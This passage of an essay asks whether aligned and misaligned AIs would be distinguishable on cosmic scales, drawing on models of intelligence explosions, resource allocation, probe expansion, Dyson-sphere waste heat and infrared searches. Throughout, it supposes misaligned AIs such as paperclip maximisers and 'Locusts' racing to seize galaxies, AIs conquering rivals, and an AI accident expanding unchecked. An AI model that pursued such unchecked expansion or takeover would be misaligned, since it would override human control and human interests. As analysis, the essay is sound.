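where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, while β is above zero and represents ideas becoming harder to find. If L stays constant, A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), so its growth rate after t years is about 1/(βt). With β = 1, technology improves by 1% a year after a century of research and by 0.0001% a year after a million years.

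If the researchers are AIs, better technology also provides more research labour. The equation then becomes dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β), and if λ is greater than β, A becomes infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes this to mean that the equation must stop applying at some point, perhaps because A approaches an upper limit and the curve flattens into an S. An intelligence explosion would therefore bring technological maturity sooner and shorten the computing stage.

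The computing stage might be very short by the standards of space travel. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put its current growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach the limits in 20 to 30 years. Growth is unlikely to stay that regular, and Genewein and colleagues expect bottlenecks to slow it at a point nobody can yet predict. An AI might also still have a lot to work out after it reaches the limits. But even if the stage lasted a thousand times as long, it would be shorter than the time light takes to cross the galaxy.

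### Dividing the matter

An AI with a product goal must choose how much matter to use for computers. Omohundro described a general rule for such choices, the "resource balance principle". For example, a body has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly larger lungs, it would be better for the heart to have some of the lungs' space. At the best division, a little extra space would help the body equally whether it went to the heart or the lungs.

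The following model applies this rule to computers and products. It is a simple illustration and does not come from any of the works discussed here. An AI has M units of matter. It uses c units for computers and turns the other M − c into products. The computers find better ways of making the products, so each remaining unit of matter yields f(c), and total output is

f(c)(M − c).

At the best c, moving a little more matter from products to computers gains exactly as much as it loses:

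f′(c)(M − c) = f(c).

Suppose first that research runs into a ceiling, with f(c) = c/(c + k). The yield can never exceed 1, and it reaches half of that when c = k. The condition becomes c² + 2kc − kM = 0, so

c = −k + √(k² + kM).

If k = 1 and M = 1,000,000, the best c is about 999, or 0.1% of the matter. With that many computers, the yield is 99.9% of its ceiling. If the AI acquires more matter, it builds more computers, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

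Now suppose there is no ceiling and f(c) = c^a. The best share of matter to turn into computers is then a/(1 + a), however much matter there is. For a = 0.5, one third of the matter becomes computers.

A logarithmic function gives results in between. Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility that linear improvement in AI capabilities requires exponential growth in effective compute, which corresponds to f(c) = ln(1 + c).

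| Matter M | Share for computers if f = c/(c + 1) | Share if f = ln(1 + c) | Share if f = √c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 12% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 33% |
| 10¹² | 0.0001% | 4% | 33% |

Computers take at most half of the matter in all of these cases. This is true whenever f(0) ≥ 0 and each extra computer helps less than the one before, because then f(c) ≥ c·f′(c), and substituting this into the condition for the best c gives M − c ≥ c. An AI with a product goal would turn most of its matter into computers only if returns to thinking increased with scale.

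If the product has a fixed size, physics makes it more likely that the returns to computing have a ceiling. If the smallest acceptable paperclip weighs a gram, a tonne of matter can never become more than a million paperclips, however well the factory is designed. Computers would then be worth keeping only if they could find more matter or protect what the AI already had. Von Wendt's remarks about outrunning light and creating new universes are so important to his argument because the returns might never run out if research could keep finding new places to put squiggles.

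The ceiling might also rise as the AI grows, because light is too slow for one central computer to run factories in a thousand star systems, so each system would need its own computers. If k is always 1% of M, for example, the best share for computers stays at about 9%.

### Defending it

Von Wendt's argument that the AI would keep thinking forever relies on rivals, and rivals can make a large difference in the same model. Suppose two AIs each have M units of matter, and each keeps a fraction of its products equal to its fraction of all the computers. If one AI has c units of computers and the other has k, f(c) is again c/(c + k), but k now depends on the other AI's choice. When each does the best it can against the other, k = c and both use M/3 for computers, however large M is. With many equal rivals, the share of matter each uses for computers approaches one half. No fixed amount of computing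 is enough, because the fraction each AI keeps depends on how many computers it has relative to the others.

Something like this already happens in cybersecurity. Genewein and colleagues write that as AI gets cheaper and more widely available, attackers and defenders both have an incentive to use much more of it. Whether it would happen between AIs in space depends on whether computing power decides who wins. Omohundro described the balance between attack and defence as a critical question that people were only beginning to understand. He suggested a defence that would need few resources, called energy encryption. A weaker AI would scramble its stored energy in a way that only it could reverse, and would destroy the key if a stronger AI conquered it. The stronger AI would then gain more from trade than from conquest. If defences like this work, neither side needs to turn a third of its matter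 into computers.

O'Connell and colleagues expect contests between AIs to end with a single winner. They argue that a more intelligent AI could acquire any skill a weaker one had, so it would gain nothing by cooperating. They say this depends on intelligence being effectively unbounded and growing at different speeds in different AIs. If both AIs reached technological maturity, neither could keep pulling ahead, and a lasting truce would be more plausible. If one did win, it would have no known rival left.

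That leaves the rival that may or may not exist. Let p be the probability that there is one and R the number of units of computers it has. If the AI keeps everything when there is no rival and c/(c + R) when there is, its expected output is

(1 − p + p·c/(c + R))(M − c).

For p = 1%, the best c is at most about 0.25% of M for any R. The AI needs only a few computers against a weak rival, and even a large number would save little against a very strong one. Von Wendt is right that a possible rival always gives extra computers some value, but the AI would build them only if they were worth more than the squiggles it could make from the same matter. An AI that thought a powerful rival quite likely would build many more computers.

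### How long the likeness would last

If both AIs have computation goals, the same-structure claim holds for as long as they have energy to run their computers. The pi machine and the AI that simulates happy minds would both need power plants, cooling equipment and some defences, but most of what they built would be for computing. This would remain true even if they stopped doing research.

If at least one of the AIs has a product goal, the claim that they differ only in their computations can hold only during an early computing stage. The model describes the final division of matter, but a young AI can postpone making its products and later recycle its computers into them. It should keep postponing as long as another year of research raises its eventual output by a larger percentage than a year's delay lowers it. If output is proportional to technology, technology follows Jones's equation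 with β = 1 and a constant number of researchers, and each year's delay reduces the final output by a millionth, the computing stage lasts about a million years. A ceiling on the yield would end it sooner.

After that, a paperclip maximiser with no strong rivals would be mostly paperclips. One with equally strong rivals might remain one-third to one-half computers, but its structure would still differ from the pi machine's. How easily an astronomer could tell them apart would depend on what the products look like from a distance.

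Most places would not go through a computing stage. The AI needs to find the best design for a paperclip factory only once, and can then send it by radio to probes that have already left. If the probes travel at 99% of light speed and the research finishes T years after they leave, the signal catches up with them 100T years after they leave. That is 3,000 years for 30 years of research and 100 million years for a million years of research, which is still short compared with the billions of years that expansion between galaxies could take. Any probe that reached a new galaxy after that could start making paperclips as soon as it had built a factory.

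## Would an AI's values change how fast and how far it spreads?

The probes in the last example travelled at 99% of light speed, whatever their makers wanted. If one AI spread faster than another, it would occupy a larger region of space at any given date, and an astronomer might measure the difference without knowing what either AI was building. An AI that wants to create good lives might seem certain to spread more slowly, because it would rather use a galaxy's resources to support those lives than burn them to reach the next galaxy.

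Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that a civilisation trying to create happiness would spread almost as fast as one trying only to spread. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding from neighbouring places at about the same time, with nobody else in the part of the universe they can reach. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can, and create little happiness or even create misery. If the Locusts would inevitably take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians could do little to stop the universe going to waste. But an even split could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having it all.

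### A hundredth of a light year

An aligned and a misaligned civilisation would both send von Neumann probes. Each probe has to travel between galaxies at close to the greatest possible speed and then build launchers and more probes, so it needs an AI, astronomical records and a large library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Shulman suggested that instructions to create welfare later might add a billionth to that amount. These could be a description of the goal itself, or just a command to obey orders that travel behind the frontier.

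Engines, shielding and construction machinery would weigh far more than the data, so the extra instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, a delay of about four days at nearly the speed of light. Uneven distances between stars, collisions and supernovae would cause much longer delays, so which group reached most stars first would depend on luck.

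The Eudaimonians would also have to avoid settling down too early. In Shulman's plan, they race on like the Locusts until their probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn their resources to welfare. They would burn a star system if doing so sped up the frontier enough to leave them with more resources for good lives. As the reachable universe filled up, each sacrifice would gain them less territory, so they would make fewer of them, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

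This works only because the race ends, since the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to reach. Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) puts the limit for a departure today at about 16.7 billion light years, measured in present-day distances, even for a ship travelling at almost the speed of light. If the race continued for a trillion trillion light years, a loss of one trillionth would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them.

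Shulman's argument is a special case of Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's way of making money and keep the proceeds. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith 2025) describes a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser. Both can do the same things everywhere until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. If so, their frontiers would move at the same speed.

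### Burning the commons

Shulman was responding to an argument that competition would ruin this kind of plan. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists spreading between "oases", such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis for a while and then launches N seeds, of which only one in A survives the journey. If there are plenty of empty oases ahead, the average colony founds

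G = N/A

new ones. Let x be the distance between one generation and the next, and τ the time between them. The frontier then moves at x/τ.

Suppose that G is 2 at the frontier. Some colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still increase in number while pulling ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This can repeat until nobody can go faster without dying out. The frontier then moves at the highest x/τ compatible with G = 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches founds another colony.

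This result doesn't depend on the founders' goals, so two civilisations with different goals could end up with the same kind of frontier because selection had removed everyone who chose otherwise. But Hanson's assumptions are demanding. The colonists' values must vary or mutate, colonies must be free to act on them, property rights over empty oases must be unenforceable, and the process must go on long enough for selection to work.

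Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. An astronomer looking at the region behind the frontier might see unused starlight and perhaps the remains of mines and launchers, rather than a galaxy full of computers. Hanson admits that slower colonists with other preferences might come later and use what the first wave left. Colonists who started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached less than half of its volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

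In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share if they began with a large share of the frontier, competed as hard as everyone else, and used oases only after these were too far behind to affect the race. But he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Hanson had also pointed him to a later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), in which he argues that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or tread lightly depends on how strongly they coordinate.

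Other commenters doubted that the Eudaimonians would keep their values as they spread. One worried that mutants might drop the goal of creating happiness and outrun the rest. Shulman answered that computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes harmful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. By his figures, a mutant that merely deleted the instructions would also gain only a trillionth in speed. A mutant that began burning whole galaxies for fuel might gain more, so the argument depends on how much speed burning a galaxy can add.

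The same commenter asked who would fund happiness billions of light years away, and whether colonies would have to spend everything on attack and defence. Shulman thought that few people would support launching Locusts, whereas probes with a further purpose could offer their backers protection and scientific information. On defence, he pointed to the great distances between stars. He conceded that the need for defence might disrupt plans lasting trillions of years, but a colony could at least use its resources quickly by computing. In that case, the threat of attack would change how fast both civilisations used their resources, whatever they used them for.

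### What extra speed costs

Speed becomes expensive near the speed of light, and Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how expensive. Suppose a civilisation turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes then travel at

v = c√(1 − f²).

The probes travel at 0.8c if 60% of the mass becomes probes, at about 0.995c if 10% does, and at about 0.99995c if 1% does. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% leaves the civilisation with a tenth as many probes, each only half a per cent faster.

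Dust and gas also limit how fast probes can travel. By Sandberg's figures, the thin gas between stars would heat a probe travelling at 86% of light speed with 46 kilowatts per square metre, and one at 94% with about 150. Thicker shields help up to a point, beyond which extra fuel helps very little. Sandberg concludes that the fuel needed to reach the greatest feasible speed is a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. At about 96% of light speed, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the million billion stars in a supercluster.

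Hanson's colonists travel short distances through many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to act. Sandberg's probes fly so far in one trip that there are only a few generations, which weakens the case for a wildfire expansion but doesn't rule it out. Sandberg finds that sending enormous numbers of probes could still be rational if the route is so dangerous that nearly all of them fail, or if two sides are racing at the maximum possible speed and each extra probe is another chance to arrive first.

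A race between equally fast civilisations might also encourage them to collect resources before going far. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group heads straight for a star 200 light years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. A second group could travel at only 0.55c if it left directly, and would need 361 years, but it can arrive after 214 by gathering resources near home first. The first group could also have arrived sooner by doing this. An AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to create happy lives would have the same reason to start with the nearby stars.

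Aligned and misaligned AIs would also have the same reason to avoid a wasteful race. Carlsmith points out that both want to have resources left over, so they could agree not to burn galaxies for tiny gains in speed. Locusts, which value the burning itself, would refuse. By this reasoning, a burnt-out region would be a sign of Locusts or of a failed agreement, and a paperclip maximiser might burn no more than a civilisation with excellent values. Carlsmith concedes that Locusts are a rather convenient counterexample, since anyone can invent a goal that happens to help an AI win.

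### Speed, delay and fuel

A model of expansion on the largest scales needs very little information about what the civilisations want. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) describes a civilisation's strategy with three numbers: the speed v of its probes, the delay T between their arrival and the first visible change, and the rate Γ at which it uses up fuel. Separate parameters set how often such civilisations appear and how much matter any of them can use.

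The civilisation expands as a sphere. If it starts at time t₀, its probes have reached a radius of

r(t) = ∫ v/a(t′) dt′, from t₀ to t,

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The visible part of its territory reaches only as far as r(t − T), because the probes must multiply and build before anything changes enough to see from a great distance. Olson assumes that the first wave is invisible because it consists of small spacecraft spread thinly through space. The second wave brings Dyson spheres, dismantled stars and waste heat, the energy that the civilisation has to radiate away after using it. In his default scenario v is half the speed of light and T is 100 million years, so the two waves are about 50 million light years apart. The galaxies between them belong to the civilisation but look untouched.

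If the delay is long enough, astronomers might never see the second wave before it reaches them. Suppose the probes pass two distant galaxies in turn, and each galaxy visibly changes 800 million years later. By then the expansion of the universe has moved the galaxies further apart, so the visible edge can appear to move between them faster than light, although nothing travels that fast. In a scenario with this delay and probes travelling at 0.94c, civilisations fill 98.8% of the universe by today but are visible from only 2.5% of the rest.

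Once a civilisation has taken over a region, it converts the usable matter there into radiation. Of an initial amount M₀, the amount left after time t is

M(t) = M₀e^(−Γt),

so half of it is gone after ln 2/Γ. Olson assumes that civilisations can eventually convert between 1% and 5% of all cosmic matter. That is a lot, because most matter is dark matter, which he expects to stay out of reach, and ordinary matter makes up only about a sixth of the total. He calls his estimates of how much matter life could consume, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses".

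If civilisations did this everywhere, they would slightly change the expansion of the universe itself. In general relativity, pressure adds to the gravity that slows the expansion:

a″/a = −(4πG/3)(ρ + 3p) + Λ/3,

where ρ is density, p is pressure and Λ is the cosmological constant, which speeds the expansion up. Matter has almost no pressure, but radiation has p = ρ/3, so converting matter into radiation at first doubles its braking effect. Later the radiation thins out and the rate of expansion returns to normal, but the universe remains a little smaller than it would have been.

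| Olson's scenario | Matter civilisations can convert | Time to use half of it | Largest fractional change in the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tame | 1% | 10 billion years | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Default | 2.5% | 10 billion years | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Aggressive | 5% | 1 billion years | nearly 10⁻³ |

Olson includes an AI accident among the possible causes of expansion. Someone might switch on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and too few safeguards, and it would have no reason to stop at the edge of its home planet or galaxy. The same equations describe this AI and a civilisation that expanded on purpose. Olson's 2016 paper adds that even if most advanced species live like monks, their rare accidents with AI could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

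The accident and the deliberate expansion might still look different. Two civilisations look alike in the model if they have the same v, T and Γ, but Olson's equations allow these to differ. His best argument for a shared value concerns v, the expansion speed. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, notes that people are already developing spacecraft meant to reach 0.2c, while no one can reach 1c. The difficulty rises steeply somewhere in between, so he expects all ambitious civilisations to reach nearly the same practical limit. Sandberg's calculations support this. No similar limit forces two civilisations to share the same T or Γ.

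*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses an even simpler model, with only a launch rate, a speed and a starting time. If waves of expansion could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at 0.1c, launches from one galaxy in a million would have filled half of the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Kipping calls a galaxy "infected" when it can no longer produce observers like us. An AI that spread everywhere but protected every planet where life might evolve would not count, so an AI's values affect whether the model covers it, even though the equations don't include goals.

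### Patience, caution and haste

An aligned AI might want to think for a long time before launching anything. If it had no rivals, it would lose very little by waiting. A 1,000-year delay would reduce its maximum reach of 16.7 billion light years by 1,000 light years, so it would lose about one in every 5.6 million of the galaxies it could otherwise have reached. From a distance, the resulting future would look the same as one without the delay.

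Waiting 1,000 years would matter far more if a rival left at once from the same place. If both had the same top speed, the rival would reach every galaxy 1,000 years earlier. The patient AI could catch up only by using the time to design faster probes. Over a billion light years, probes that were faster by one part in a million would make up for the delay, but even that gain would be impossible if both AIs had already reached the practical limit. In the discussion below Carlsmith's talk, one commenter warned that a race to launch probes could put those who want to reflect more at a disadvantage. The patient AI might lose nearly every galaxy because its values led it to wait, but the universe would still fill at almost the same rate.

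Caution about replication could reduce an AI's reach much more. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) defends a quiet kind of expansion, in which a civilisation bans open-ended replication but still sends out small probes with archives, instruments and the means to repair themselves. Sandberg's figures suggest how much such restrictions might limit expansion between galaxies. A probe that leaves at 0.5c and never speeds up again can eventually get about 4.0 billion light years away, because cosmic expansion gradually slows it. One that stops every billion years to relaunch itself with local resources can get about 7.5 billion. An AI that forbade its probes to build anything on the way would therefore reach only about 15% of the volume it otherwise could. The difference would be easy to see, but it would be evidence of caution rather than of alignment, since a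 misaligned AI might also fear that its copies would turn against it.

Caution towards other life would mostly affect T, because some probes can fly on while others stay behind to look for life. Even a survey lasting 100,000 years would add little to Olson's delay of 100 million years. But an AI might leave a galaxy untouched until any life there had enough time to become intelligent. Olson assumes that this takes at least 4.5 billion years on a new planet, so T would be dozens of times longer than in his default scenario. If the AI protected only the promising planets and used the other stars at once, T would be normal. Whether aligned agents would decide not to expand at all depends on what people would want on reflection, but Olson points out that everyone would have to agree to stay at home, because a single launch is enough to start expansion.

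Willingness to burn resources affects speed only slightly, because in Sandberg's formula even enormous increases in the resources used add less and less speed. But it affects Γ directly. An AI that uses half of its remaining fuel every billion years will have used 99.9% of it after 10 billion years, whereas one with a half-life of 10 billion years will have used only half. With equal amounts of fuel, the first starts out ten times as bright. Shulman's two civilisations might expand at the same speed and then differ in this way, because the Eudaimonians would stop burning galaxies once the race was over. But a misaligned AI could use its fuel just as slowly, and might even wait for a colder universe before using most of its energy. An aligned AI might burn its fuel early because people alive now would rather not wait, or because it feared an attack.

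## Does the use made of a star's energy show in its waste heat?

However fast an AI uses up its fuel, it has to get rid of the energy. The Sun gives off enough energy in about a week to overcome the Earth's gravity and scatter the whole planet into space. A shell one centimetre thick around the Sun, at the Earth's distance, would have roughly the Earth's mass, so it would soon melt and fly apart if it stored the sunlight. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, therefore assumes that any long-lived Dyson sphere gives off energy as fast as it takes it in.

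This balance is enough to work out how warm the sphere is. Suppose a shell of radius R captures all the light of a star with radius R\* and surface temperature T\*, and eventually turns all of that energy into heat. A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is a constant, so

4πR²σT⁴ = 4πR\*²σT\*⁴, which gives T = T\*(R\*/R)^(1/2).

The Sun's surface is about 5,770 K. A shell at 1 au, the Earth's distance from the Sun, would therefore be about 394 K, or 121 °C. This temperature doesn't depend on what the shell does with the energy, so a shell of paperclips that did nothing would be just as warm, provided it blocked all the light.

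The solid shell only simplifies the calculation. In an earlier review, Wright (2020) showed that a star exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would stop the shell from drifting into the star. Real builders would use a swarm of separate satellites.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Computers face a further limit. The Landauer limit is the least heat that a computer releases when it erases one bit of memory at temperature T:

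kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Having one possible state instead of two lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and adding entropy S to surroundings at temperature T takes TS of heat. At 394 K, each erased bit releases at least 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer at half that temperature could erase twice as many bits with the same energy.

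A Dyson sphere can get rid of entropy only by radiating it into space. Radiation that carries away power L at temperature T also carries away entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T. Some of this entropy arrived with the starlight, and the rest is available for computing. If each operation erases one bit, the fastest possible rate is

r = (4/3) · L/(kT ln 2) · (1 − T/T\*).

For the shell at 1 au, this comes to about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ operations a second. The factor of 4/3 only appears to violate the Landauer limit. Wright explains that the limit applies to each small amount of heat separately, and the radiation carries some of that heat away at temperatures below the surface's.

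Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, might do more operations for the same heat, though they would still have to erase some bits to correct errors. Two shells could therefore give off the same heat while one did far more computing.

### Three uses of starlight

Wright considers both computing and what he calls dissipative activities, which include keeping plants and animals alive, running factories and moving things around. The energy may first become electricity, food or motion, but friction and metabolism eventually turn it into heat. In a shell at 1 au, an ideal engine could first convert about 93% of the sunlight into useful work, but the shell would still be at 394 K because all the energy ends up in the same radiators.

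The result changes if the work leaves the shell, for example as a powerful radio beam. Wright also puts turning energy into matter in this category, since antimatter might be a valuable fuel. The energy then stays nearby, but it doesn't warm the radiators. A perfectly orderly beam carries no entropy, so the shell has to radiate all the entropy that arrived with the starlight and, if it wastes nothing, no more than that. Equating the two flows of entropy gives

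4πR²·(4/3)σT³ = 4πR\*²·(4/3)σT\*³, so T = T\*(R\*/R)^(2/3).

At 1 au, the shell's temperature is about 161 K, or −112 °C. The share of the star's energy that reappears as heat is T/T\*, the ratio of the shell's temperature to the star's, which is less than 3%. If the shell turned the other 97% into matter and antimatter, it would produce about 4 million tonnes a second.

| Use of the Sun's light at 1 au | Temperature of the shell | Share that reappears as heat | Greatest possible output |
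|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 394 K | 100% | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second |
| Living things, factories, transport | 394 K | 100% | 93% of the energy does useful work first |
| Radio beam or stored matter | 161 K | 2.8% | 97% of the energy leaves or is stored |

One difference of purpose therefore shows clearly in the heat, though only in the ideal case. Wright also calculates temperatures for less efficient engines, which have to turn starlight into heat before they can use it. By his formulas, a shell at 1 au with such engines would be at about 268 K while exporting work, and about 22% of the energy would reappear as heat. The shell's temperature would also be a poor guide to a mixture of uses, because it depends only on the fourth root of the heat. If an AI beamed away 10% of its energy and used the rest for computing, its shell would be at 384 K, just 10 K colder than if it beamed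 away nothing. If it beamed away half, the shell would be at 331 K.

Spacing the satellites farther apart can have an effect of the same size. In a sparse swarm, each satellite can radiate in nearly every direction, which by Wright's rough estimate gives it almost four times the effective area for radiating heat. A sparse computing swarm at 1 au could then be as cold as 278 K, the same temperature as a closed shell that beamed away three quarters of its energy.

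### Where to put the material

Builders with different purposes might also arrange their material differently. The computer scientist Robert Bradbury imagined a "matrioshka brain", a set of computing shells nested like Russian dolls, in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that this gains nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. With an inner shell at temperature T₁ and an outer one at T₂, the total computing rate is proportional to

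(1/T₁ − 1/T\*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T\*,

which is what the outer shell could have done on its own. With less efficient engines, the inner shell actually reduces the total.

Nesting does help with dissipative activities, because a garden in an outer shell can run on energy that a factory in an inner shell has already used. In Wright's example, five shells with temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K do useful work at 3.56 times the star's power output. The total exceeds the star's output because it counts the same energy each time a shell uses it. An infinite number of shells over the same temperature range would reach only about 5.4 times the star's output. Around the Sun, the 10 K shell would need a radius of about 1,500 au and more than two million times the area of a shell at 1 au, so it would be worthwhile for few builders.

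A star whose waste heat came from layers at very different temperatures might therefore be powering gardens or factories rather than ideal computers. But Wright points out that computers that use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, as today's do, would also benefit from nested shells, because the number of operations they can do depends on how much energy they get and not on their temperature. An AI calculating digits of pi with inefficient chips might build many shells, then replace them with one when its chips improved.

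Distance from the star is also a poor guide to how its energy is used. Satellites orbiting at random in a swarm sometimes block one another's light. They lose more light to this shadowing if they are close to the star, and let more escape through the gaps if they are further out. Wright finds that the best distance for a given total area of satellites is usually about 70% of the radius of a solid shell of the same area for computing, and about 40% for the other two uses. With enough material for a solid shell at 1 au, a computing swarm would be at about 0.7 au and 471 K, and a swarm of gardens at about 0.4 au and 623 K. An astronomer could measure that difference, but a computing swarm with a third as much material would be as close to the star and as warm as the gardens.

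Computing gives an AI a stronger reason to build a cold shell. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014) calculate in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* that lowering a shell's temperature from 290 K to 29 K takes 10,000 times as much radiating surface. This would raise the share of energy available for useful work only from 95% to 99.5%, which would hardly be worthwhile for a civilisation that used the energy to grow plants. By the Landauer limit, though, it would let a computer do about ten times as many operations with the same energy. A patient AI with plenty of spare matter and a computation goal might think that worthwhile. If matter is scarce, small, hot spheres are better for every purpose by the same calculation, because doubling the material increases the computing rate by only about 20%.

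### What this implies about values

Wright concludes that the broad properties of a Dyson sphere vary with its purpose by only a factor of a few, so searchers "need not guess too precisely about the means and motives" of the builders. This supports part of the claim that aligned and misaligned futures would look alike, because the three uses he considers (computing, dissipation and exporting work) have very little to do with alignment. Simulating happy minds and calculating digits of pi are both computing. Forests and paperclip factories are both dissipative, and an AI with any expansive goal might export work while launching probes. Two computers that draw the same power and are cooled in the same way give off the same heat, whichever programs they run.

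But the argument assumes that the builders want to use nearly all of a star's light. It doesn't address the possibility that an AI would leave half the stars it reached uncovered because it, or the people it served, liked the night sky. A galaxy with half its starlight captured would give off roughly half as much waste heat as a fully captured one, whatever its builders did with the energy. Waste heat therefore indicates fairly well how much energy an AI takes, but it is a poor guide to what the AI wants the energy for.

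### Searching whole galaxies

Astronomers have looked for this heat, mostly in the hope of finding extraterrestrial civilisations. The G-HAT project (short for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies") describes a civilisation by five quantities, the AGENT parameters:

- α is the starlight the civilisation captures.
- ε is the energy it gets from other sources, such as nuclear fuel or a black hole.
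- γ is its waste heat.
- ν is the energy it disposes of in other ways, such as radio beams.
- T_waste is the temperature of the waste heat.

Astronomers express the first four as fractions of the available starlight. In a steady state,

α + ε = γ + ν.

The computing shell at 1 au has α = γ = 1. The ideal radio transmitter has α = 1, γ = 0.028 and ν = 0.972. Wright and colleagues estimate that humanity's waste heat, mostly from fossil fuels, is about 0.0001 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that fed Jupiter's mass into a spinning black hole over 5 billion years could get about as much energy as the Sun provides. It could do this without blocking any light, in which case α would be 0 but γ could still be 1.

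Heat is easier to detect than missing starlight, because stars are fairly dim at the long infrared wavelengths where warm objects glow. At long enough wavelengths, a civilisation multiplies the brightness of its star or galaxy by about

1 − α + γ(T\*/T_waste)³.

If an expanding AI captures 15% of the light of stars at 4,000 K and gives it off as heat at 255 K, the visible light dims by 15%, while the infrared light becomes nearly 600 times as bright. This heat is hard to attribute to an AI, because many galaxies are full of dust, which also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat.

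*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search of about 100,000 galaxies using data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. None of the galaxies could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than 50% of it into waste heat, and only if nearly all of their infrared light came from technology. One of the 50 was Arp 220, a galaxy full of dust and newly formed stars.

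A larger share of waste heat is easier to rule out, and *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets a limit on how common galaxies with that much waste heat could be. It treats all the light from each of 19,617 nearby galaxies in the two longest WISE wavelength bands as possible waste heat, and adds a margin for error. If a fraction f of galaxies contained a detectable civilisation, the chance of finding none among N would be about e^(−fN), which falls to 5% when f = 3/N. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies produce 300 K waste heat equal to 21% or more of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

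Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, objected that this method can only set an upper limit on the amount of heat and could never identify a civilisation. The method also excluded galaxies whose infrared colours suggested rapid star formation or an active black hole, and a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have similar colours. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged that problem but found that including those galaxies hardly changed their limit.

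Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but in far more detail. They used brightness measurements in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, to model each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, with and without Dyson spheres. To test the method, they added artificial waste heat to the data and checked whether they could recover it. They could detect Dyson spheres that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight in old galaxies that form few stars, and about 20% in star-forming spiral galaxies.

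None of the 129 galaxies fitted a model with Dyson spheres better than one without them. For the typical quiet galaxy without a bright central black hole, Curtis and colleagues put the captured share of starlight below 0.3%. They needed a share of 4–5% for a detection, because a little extra heat doesn't justify the more complicated model. With so few galaxies, they can say only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have Dyson spheres capturing a quarter of their starlight.

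These limits are for spheres warmer than about 100 K. For colder ones, Curtis and colleagues cite the astronomer Brian Lacki, who considered galaxies enclosed behind a screen only slightly warmer than the cosmic background radiation. The Landauer limit might be a reason to build such a screen. The Planck space telescope could have detected one around any of roughly three million galaxies, but a catalogue from the telescope contained none. The result applies only to galaxies that are completely covered.

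Together, the surveys suggest that nearby galaxies very rarely contain AIs that have captured most of the starlight. They can't show whether aligned or misaligned AIs are the rare ones. Curtis and colleagues also estimate that the searches can detect only energy capture about 20 orders of magnitude beyond that of humanity's present solar panels in space.

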